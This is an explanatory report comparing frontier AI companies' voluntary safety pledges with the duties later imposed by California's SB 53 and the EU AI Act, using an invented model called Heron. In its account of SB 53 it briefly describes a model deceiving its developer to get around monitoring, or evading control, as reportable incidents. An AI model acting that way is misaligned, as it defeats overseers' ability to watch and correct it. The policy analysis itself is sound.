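# Did voluntary frontier AI safety commitments predict what companies did once the law could penalise them?

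## What AI companies promised and when the promises became enforceable

Frontier AI safety commitments are public promises that the largest AI companies have made since 2023 about how they will handle their most powerful models. The companies promised, among other things, to test those models for dangerous abilities, publish the results and hold back any model they could not make safe. At first no law required any of this. In 2025 and 2026 the European Union and California turned parts of the promises into legal duties, and since 2 August 2026 the EU has been able to fine companies that break its rules.

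The same companies made voluntary promises first and came under legal duties later, and both the promises and the duties are written and dated. This makes it possible to test whether a company's voluntary promise predicts what it will do once a breach can cost it money.

There are two separate questions here: whether the companies as a group disclosed more once the law applied, and whether the companies with the best early records also behaved best later. Every company could double the detail in its safety reports while their ranking stayed the same, or the laggards could catch up, in which case the early record would have predicted very little. The test is also imperfect because there are few companies and their models grew far more capable over the same years, which by itself gives a company more to report.

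### From a test to a release decision

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Lawmakers need a measurable criterion, so they mostly use the amount of computation that went into training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. According to the European Commission, the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most advanced. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the EU's strictest rules for such models but not SB 53.

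Suppose a company is training a model called Heron. The company has already published a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework includes thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which it requires a stated action. For biology, the company has written 50 laboratory-planning problems and set the threshold at 30 correct answers, because it believes that a model this good could give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Heron solves 34 of the problems.

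The stated action in this case is to add safeguards, measures that lower the risk from a model, before anyone outside the company can use Heron. The company builds a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions and moves Heron's weights to better-protected machines. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. The company then invites outside testers to get past the filter. It has to delay the release until they fail, or succeed so rarely that it can accept the remaining risk. It then releases Heron with a system card (some companies call it a model card), a report on the tests, risks and safeguards.

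The company chose almost every number in this case. It picked the 50 problems, set the threshold at 30 and decided how many successful attacks were too many. A month before the test, it could have raised the threshold to 40, and it would then have released Heron without extra safeguards.

### The White House pledges of 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden convened Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to announce eight commitments, which the White House summarised in a fact sheet, now in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised:

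- to have their own staff and outsiders probe models for dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming;
- to share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- to protect the weights of unreleased models;
- to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
- to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images;
- to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
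- to research societal risks such as bias;
- to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), model-specific commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. OpenAI could therefore have published nothing further about GPT-4 without breaking a commitment.

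The commitments were also temporary, as the companies intended them to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. Nobody specified whether a European or a Californian law would count, so a company could now argue that its White House pledge has lapsed because a legal duty has replaced it.

The eight commitments include no promise to withhold a model. The White House's preamble mentions a duty to make products safe before release, but none of the commitments covers what happens if a test goes badly.

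### The Seoul commitments of 2024

That promise came ten months later, on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). All seven of the original White House companies signed, alongside others such as xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. The UK government added more names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute puts the total at twenty.

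Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The commitments also specify what a framework covers. A company assesses the risks of its models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless safeguards reduce it, explains how it chose them and gives examples. It describes the safeguards that will keep the risk below those thresholds. It also sets out how it will respond if a model reaches a threshold, and continues to develop and deploy the model only if it assesses that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

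This promise is stronger because it covers development as well as release. A company that finds it cannot make a half-trained model safe is supposed to stop training it. But the promise is weakened because the company sets the threshold and judges the remaining risk, and no outsider has to agree with either decision. Governments may give input on the thresholds, again "as appropriate". The signatories did accept one check on vagueness, since it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Heron's 30 problems out of 50 would meet that standard, but a threshold of "unacceptable danger" with no further detail would not.

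The remaining paragraphs concern accountability. Signatories promised to give people inside the company the responsibility and resources to carry out the commitments, to report publicly on how they were doing so, and to explain what part outsiders play in checking them. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, but should still share the details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They may also change their approach if they announce the changes publicly and give reasons.

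Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist then leading an international report on AI risks, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, he added that the commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

### Five kinds of promise

Most of the companies' pledges about severe risks fall into five categories, some of which outsiders can check much more easily than others.

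- To publish: the company puts out a safety framework by a deadline, or a system card with a new model. Anyone can see whether the document exists and when it appeared. Whether it is complete is harder to tell.
- To test: the company looks for dangerous capabilities before release. Outsiders mostly depend on the company's own account, unless independent testers took part and are free to talk.
- To install safeguards: the company adds filters, monitoring, security or limits on access. Outsiders can attack a public filter, but they cannot inspect the security around the weights.
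- To pause: the company stops developing a model, or does not release it, if it cannot bring the risk below the threshold.
- To account for changes: the company announces revisions to its framework and explains them. Outsiders can compare the old version with the new one.

In the White House pledges, companies promised to publish, to test and to install safeguards. The Seoul signatories added promises to pause and to account for changes.

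A promise to pause is the hardest of these to score because it takes effect only when a model reaches a threshold and the safeguards fall short. A company that has never paused may have kept its word, set its thresholds so high that no model reaches them, or tested too little to notice when a model reached one.

Companies reword their frameworks all the time, so for promises to account for changes, only material changes count. A change is material if it alters what a commitment requires. Raising Heron's threshold from 30 to 40 would be material, unlike correcting the grammar of the sentence around it. If the company didn't identify the new threshold in its own account of the revision, it would have made a silent revision.

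### When the duties began

When California legislators passed SB 53 in 2025, they found that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" (findings reproduced in AGORA). They concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and it took effect about three months later.

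The EU's timetable is older and slower. Its dates in the table come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the 2027 date for older models, which comes from the Commission's answers to questions about the EU Code of Practice. Providers of general-purpose models can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. Amendments in 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but did not change the two August dates for general-purpose models.

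| Date | Place | Legal step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | EU | The AI Act enters into force, with no duties yet for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2025 | EU | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
| 1 January 2026 | California | SB 53 takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | The Commission can investigate these providers and fine them |
| 1 January 2027 | New York | The RAISE Act takes effect |
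| 1 January 2027 | Illinois | The state's frontier AI law takes effect, beginning with disclosure to the state and whistleblower rules |
| 2 August 2027 | EU | Duties reach models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois | Duties to keep a safety framework and undergo audits begin |

New York and Illinois cannot provide any evidence yet. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July and became the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). But the Illinois duties closest to the Seoul commitments take effect a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

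### Three meanings of "once enforcement arrived"

The start of enforcement can mean any of three dates. The date of application, when a legal duty begins to bind companies, was 2 August 2025 in the EU. The date of enforcement powers, when an authority can begin to investigate and penalise breaches, was 2 August 2026. The first formal use, when the authority first exercises one of those powers, was on 24 August 2026.

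The Act deliberately left a year between the first two dates. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the chapter on general-purpose models applied from August 2025 "with the exception of Article 101", which covers fines for their providers. The European Commission went further, assuring companies that signed the Code of Practice that if they did not carry out everything at once, it would treat them as acting in good faith during that first year and would not reproach them for violating the Act. Signatories therefore had a binding duty for twelve months, but also an assurance that falling somewhat short of it would bring no penalty.

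The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these providers, spent the year in what it calls technical compliance dialogues and planned to continue them after August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". The office reserved its formal powers for cases that dialogue did not resolve.

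Three weeks later the AI Office used one of its new powers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August and describes the supervision up to then as very cooperative. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, and said that not every provider had received a request.

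In California, SB 53's duties and civil penalties took effect together, so the state could penalise a large American developer seven months before the EU could.

The choice of date can change the conclusion drawn from the same documents. Suppose Heron's developer released it in November 2025 with a thin system card, and released a successor in March 2026 with a thorough one. Both cards come after the EU's date of application, so by that date the thin one suggests that a binding duty did little at first. Both come before the EU's date of enforcement powers, so by that date the company seems to have improved without any threat of a fine. California's date, 1 January 2026, falls between the two cards, so by that date the threat of a penalty seems to have worked.

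An improvement that began in August 2025, when the EU's duties started, would suggest that a duty can change conduct without a fine, whereas one that began only in August 2026, when fines became possible, would suggest that the fine mattered. Either inference is uncertain, because companies had known the EU's dates since 2024 and could prepare early, and because SB 53 took effect during the EU's penalty-free year.

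The latest period is also very short, since the EU's powers were only four months old on 6 December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* quotes a spokesperson as saying that, in its dealings with the two companies, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies had not by then seen how the EU responds to an unsatisfactory answer.

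## How the laws turn a company's own safety framework into a duty

California and the EU both built legal duties around the safety framework, the document that the Seoul signatories had promised to publish. Neither has written its own list of capability tests and passing scores. Each company still decides what its framework contains, but can now face a financial penalty for ignoring it.

### What SB 53 requires

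The statute, in AGORA's copy, applies to every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company can pass the threshold by continuing to train an old model. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller ones must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the statute's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

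A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition doesn't include bias, which the White House pledges covered.

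A large developer must write a framework for managing these risks, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including how it sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and handles the risks of using its models internally. The statute sets no minimum standards for these approaches, so the developer of Heron, the invented model whose threshold was 30 correct answers out of 50, could have chosen 45 and still had a valid framework.

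The company has to review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but the legislature did not define "material". The public may also learn of a change only after the company has acted on it. For example, Heron's developer could raise its threshold from 30 to 40 on 1 March, release Heron without extra safeguards on 2 March and explain the new threshold on 31 March. The Seoul signatories had already promised to announce changes and give reasons, and California added the deadline and the penalty.

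The company must also publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report includes basic facts such as the release date and the languages the model supports. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps they took to follow the framework. A system card that contains all this is enough. The company may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

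A company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, because the statute defines deployment as making a model available to someone else. Large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

A company must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company might not have to report that a foreign intelligence service stole its weights. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count without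 any injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks, either. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

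The whistleblower rules protect only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. A salesperson who noticed that Heron's filter was missing would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Covered staff can report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update.

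New York and Illinois follow the same pattern, with a few differences. Both allow only 72 hours to report an incident, as Levi and colleagues note. New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad authority to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The New York law has no whistleblower protections because legislators removed them from an earlier version, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Illinois adds the yearly independent audit and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

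### What the EU requires

The AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which is broader than California's "catastrophic risk" and includes large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The strictest duties apply to models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and to any others the Commission designates, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains.

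The lower threshold covers many more models. CSIS cites Epoch AI, a research group, which estimated that as of May 2026 three models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations and around fifteen with between 10^25 and 10^26. The three were Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, all from 2025, so the count probably misses newer models whose developers have not published how much computation they used in training.

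*Article 55* of the Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and keep the models and their physical infrastructure secure. The safety framework comes from the safety and security chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, as Article 55 does not mention one.

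The Code sets stricter requirements than SB 53 for what a framework contains. For the main risks, signatories must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. They must justify their criteria for accepting a risk and leave a safety margin, for instance in case their testers missed some of what the model can do. Heron's developer would therefore have to explain why a model that scores 29 is acceptable.

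A signatory proceeds with developing, releasing or using a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again, and where necessary it restricts, withdraws or recalls the model. This is close to the Seoul promise to pause, and the company still decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable.

A company should give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must include a detailed justification for accepting the risks, the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and all evaluation results relevant to it. The company adds at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the office can see how the model behaved as well as how it scored. If the office considers a company to be acting in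 good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. Each company also sends updates on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The Code requires every update to a framework or model report to include a changelog describing how and why the document changed, so updating a document without one would breach the Code even if the change were sensible. Signatories also check at least once a year whether they have followed their framework and record any instances where they did not.

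The deadline for an initial incident report depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes theft of model weights whether or not anyone is hurt;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

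### Who signed the Code and what signing changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. Of the seven companies that made the first White House pledges, only Meta and Inflection are missing from the list.

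Article 55 applies whether or not a company signs the Code, so Meta has the same four duties as OpenAI for any model with systemic risk. When checking compliance, the Commission concentrates on whether signatories adhere to the Code, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that has not signed must explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures one by one, and it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories may also receive smaller fines, because *Article 101* of the Act requires the Commission to take Code commitments into account when it sets the amount. But adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and a company can withdraw its signature at any time.

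Another difference is that California treats failure to comply with the framework as a violation in itself. Article 101 allows fines for infringing the Act, and the Code is not part of the Act. If a signatory ignored its own threshold, the Commission would have to show that the company had thereby failed in a statutory duty, such as mitigating systemic risk, and had done so intentionally or negligently.

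### What the public sees

California puts more of the paperwork on public websites, while in the EU most of the detail goes to the regulator.

| Document | California | EU, for signatories of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, with redactions | Full text to the AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| Reasons for changing the framework | Public within 30 days | Changelog to the AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
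| Report on a new model | Public, with summaries of risk assessments | Full report to the AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| Risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services only | AI Office, as part of the model report |
| Incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

Signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken a safeguard. In California, incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests, though from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised information about incidents each year.

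This matters when comparing companies before and after the duties began. A company could send the AI Office a far better report than it used to write but still publish a system card with little detail, so outsiders would see no improvement.

### Why vague promises can be safer

Under both systems, the company writes the substance of its promise and the authority holds the company to it. This gives the company a reason to promise less, or less clearly.

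Suppose Heron's developer wrote in its framework, "If a model solves 30 of our 50 biology problems, we will not release it until outside testers have attacked the filter for 200 hours without success." A rival wrote, "If a model may pose a serious biological risk, we will apply appropriate safeguards before release." Both companies' models solve 34 problems, and both companies release them after 120 hours of testing.

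Heron's developer has broken its framework, and California's attorney general needs little more than the testers' timesheets to prove it. The rival did the same thing, but it can argue that 120 hours was appropriate, and disproving that would probably require experts on each side. The company that made the clearer promise therefore faces the greater legal risk, and its lawyers may well suggest the rival's wording next time.

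Several things discourage vague commitments. The Code requires signatories to set measurable tiers, so the rival's sentence would not be enough as a complete threshold. California's attorney general could argue that a framework with no usable threshold does not meet the statute's requirement, although no court has decided how specific a framework has to be. Customers, journalists and researchers can read the public frameworks and criticise weak ones. A company can also keep its more ambitious promises separate from the document it writes for the law, as Anthropic has done. Even so, if a framework becomes less specific after a legal duty begins, that does not prove the company has become less careful, because its legal exposure changed at the same time.

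### What a violation could cost

Take a company with turnover of $20 billion in the previous year. In California the maximum is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue. In the EU the maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher:

0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

The €15 million figure matters only to companies with turnover below €500 million. California would have to prove 600 separate violations, each at the $1 million maximum, to reach $600 million. A company of this size takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes and $600 million in about 11 days.

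But a company considering breaking a rule also cares about the chance of being caught. The expected cost is the penalty multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. The company pays only if someone notices the violation and the authority pursues and proves it.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that anyone notices that Heron's testers stopped after 120 hours, a 50% chance that the authority then brings a case and a 50% chance that it wins. The overall chance of a successful case is then 7.5%. With the rival's vague wording, the authority's chance of winning might drop to 10%, which would reduce the overall chance to 1.5%. If an auditor checked the testing records every year, the chance of detection might rise to 90%, and the overall chance under Heron's precise wording would be 22.5%. These probabilities are invented, but they show how much the chance of a successful case can depend on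 detection and wording.

| Case | Chance of paying | Expected cost in California (one violation) | Expected cost in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise framework | 7.5% | $75,000 | $45 million |
| Vague framework | 1.5% | $15,000 | $9 million |
| Precise framework with an auditor | 22.5% | $225,000 | $135 million |

If releasing Heron early is worth $50 million, the EU fine deters the company only in the last row, and California's penalty never does. Even if the company were certain to pay for one California violation, it would come out $49 million ahead. The EU fine outweighs the gain only if the chance of paying it is above 8.3% ($50 million divided by $600 million).

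The table uses the maximum penalty in every case, which probably overstates the cost. EU fines must be proportionate, and the Court of Justice can reduce or cancel them. But California might count several violations in one episode, such as a breach of the company's framework, a deficient report and a false statement. In Europe, the fine may not be the worst outcome, because the European Commission can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, losing European sales of its best model for a few months could cost more than $600 million.

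### Flexibility and verification

The main argument for letting companies write the substance of their safety frameworks is that nobody knows enough yet to write it for them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, argues that lawmakers may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early, but leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later policy. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so they design the risk management and disclose how it works. If California had written Heron's 50 biology problems into law, companies might still be running them years after every new model could solve all 50.

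The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Tino Cuéllar led for Governor Newsom. Cuéllar also worked on the Carnegie report and has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who was on the Carnegie report's advisory group while at the Foundation for American Innovation, is now at OpenAI. Both men now work for companies that benefit from the flexibility, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

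Critics say that California's law relies on trusting companies and does little to verify what they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group adds that a company could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks, or drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the law "vague" on safety and on accountability, partly because it requires no independent audit. According to CSIS, a July 2025 draft of SB 53 required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill.

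The statute's text mostly supports the critics. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports and the attorney general may sue, but the statute gives nobody the job of testing models or comparing a company's records with its framework. The California policy report also found that transparency alone was insufficient and that independent verification was necessary.

The objection is weaker against the EU. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand as much access to a model as the company's own employees have, bring in independent experts and make the company switch off logging that would track what they do. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. But the Commission chooses when to use these powers and has no duty to inspect every model, so the chance of detection depends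 on its staff and priorities.

The need for flexibility is a reason to let companies choose their tests, but a much weaker reason not to check whether they ran them. An auditor can find out that Heron's testers stopped after 120 hours when its framework specified 200, even if the science of biological risk is unsettled. Illinois will require audits, and the auditors will have to explain every deviation they find, though companies will still decide how many hours of testing are enough.

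## How well companies kept their pledges before the law applied

The White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept their commitments. The evidence about the voluntary years comes from academics, nonprofit trackers and journalists, who mostly had to work from documents the companies published.

### The White House scores

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored sixteen companies on each. Fifteen of the companies had signed in 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. They ignored leaks and press reports. They based their method on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of how much AI developers disclose.

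One indicator covers the range of risks a company's red-teamers test for. The White House had named five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; the effects of connecting a model to tools; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias. Amazon had described several rounds of red-teaming for safety, security, privacy, accuracy and fairness. But Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it had tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use, so they gave it zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for this indicator.

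Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%) and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. They blamed the disagreements largely on the vague wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in company documents.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). None of the other ten scored above 53%, and Apple scored 13%. The average was 53% according to the published paper's results section, 54% according to its abstract, and 52% according to the abstract on the publisher's website.

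The top six were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on carrying out safety commitments. Membership could earn a company two of the 30 points, because the forum lets members share information about risks. Two points are worth about 7 percentage points, far less than the gap between the members' average of 74% and the other companies' 41%.

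Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each got two of the three available points, Amazon and Google got one each, and the other eleven companies got none. That adds up to 8 of 48 possible points, so the 22.9% in the paper's results section is probably a mistake.

The companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, scoring 92%, but some of those points required no action. Amazon got the point for watermarking audio because its Nova model does not produce audio. The eight companies that do make audio or image models averaged 84%.

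### What a score can hide

A company can score zero for something it did but didn't disclose. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence that they had kept their commitments, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. This matters most for the security of model weights, because a detailed public description of the defences could help a thief. The 17% figure may therefore greatly understate how secure model weights were in 2024.

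A company could also get a point it didn't deserve, because the researchers had to take the documents at face value. One that described a testing programme on its website but never ran it would get a point, while one that ran every test but published nothing would get zero. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

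Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first pledges, describes some of what the scores miss. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies, found that most were technically meeting most commitments, but often in a weak form. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws, as promised, but their schemes excluded important problems such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). An OpenAI whistleblower told the *Washington Post* that the company had planned the launch party for GPT-4o before knowing whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues could not count that against OpenAI, which they ranked first.

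The scores also can't show whether the pledges changed anything, because nobody scored the same companies on the same indicators before July 2023. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%, but the researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish a safety framework. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, twelve have published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six have not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM has only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung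 has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Twelve of the 20 signatories (60%) produced the document. The deadline put little lasting pressure on the others, since METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted twelve that December, ten months after the deadline.

Of the twelve, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, and Anthropic's dates from September 2023, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Their meeting the deadline is therefore weak evidence that the Seoul commitments had any effect. Meta published its framework in the final days before the deadline. xAI had only a draft by then. It published the finished policy in August 2025, according to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

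The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, runs the Seoul Commitment Tracker, which compares what each of the sixteen original signatories published with the components of the promise. It gives each company a letter grade for the quality of its commitments as written and, where there is evidence, for how it has carried them out. In February 2025, ten of the sixteen had failed to fulfil at least one component and six got an F. Anthropic had the highest grade, a B-.

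Six of those sixteen companies have no full framework in METR's index, so about four of the other companies faulted in the tracker must have published one, including Meta and xAI. Even the companies that fulfilled every component got no higher than a B-, partly because the project found risk thresholds vague across the group. The grades are one campaigning organisation's opinion, so the difference between neighbouring grades matters less than whether a company has a framework.

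Other reviewers also found the frameworks' contents weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve and calculated that a company adopting the best practice of every peer would score 54%, triple the median, which was therefore about 18%. It criticises vague commitments because they make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them. According to METR, nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds. Those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia do not, although the Seoul text asked every signatory to set thresholds.

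Some frameworks also had escape clauses. Meta limited its security measures to what is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google wrote that it might adopt some protections only if other developers did the same. Precise thresholds could also be lenient. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticises the framework for accepting a model that gives dishonest answers to just under half the questions in a standard test.

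### Late and missing system cards in 2025

Promises to publish a report with each new model produced the most public arguments. Three cases from 2025 show companies in different positions.

| Model | First public access | System card | Promise at issue | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March | 16 April, 22 days later | White House and Seoul | Testing took place before release, and fuller reports would follow |
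| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April | None | White House and Seoul | It was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | Dated 20 August, 42 days later | Seoul | None to the press, but an adviser said the company had run tests |

Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly fell within the White House commitment, because Google described it as its most capable model. That commitment included reporting on safety evaluations and on adversarial tests of whether the model was fit to release. A Google spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". Until it appeared, outsiders could not tell whether Google had done any safety evaluations. Transformer, in *Google breaks its promises*, considered this a bigger problem than the broken promise.

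Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out two weeks later and was six pages long. In it, Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon". Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager", and that Google replied that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

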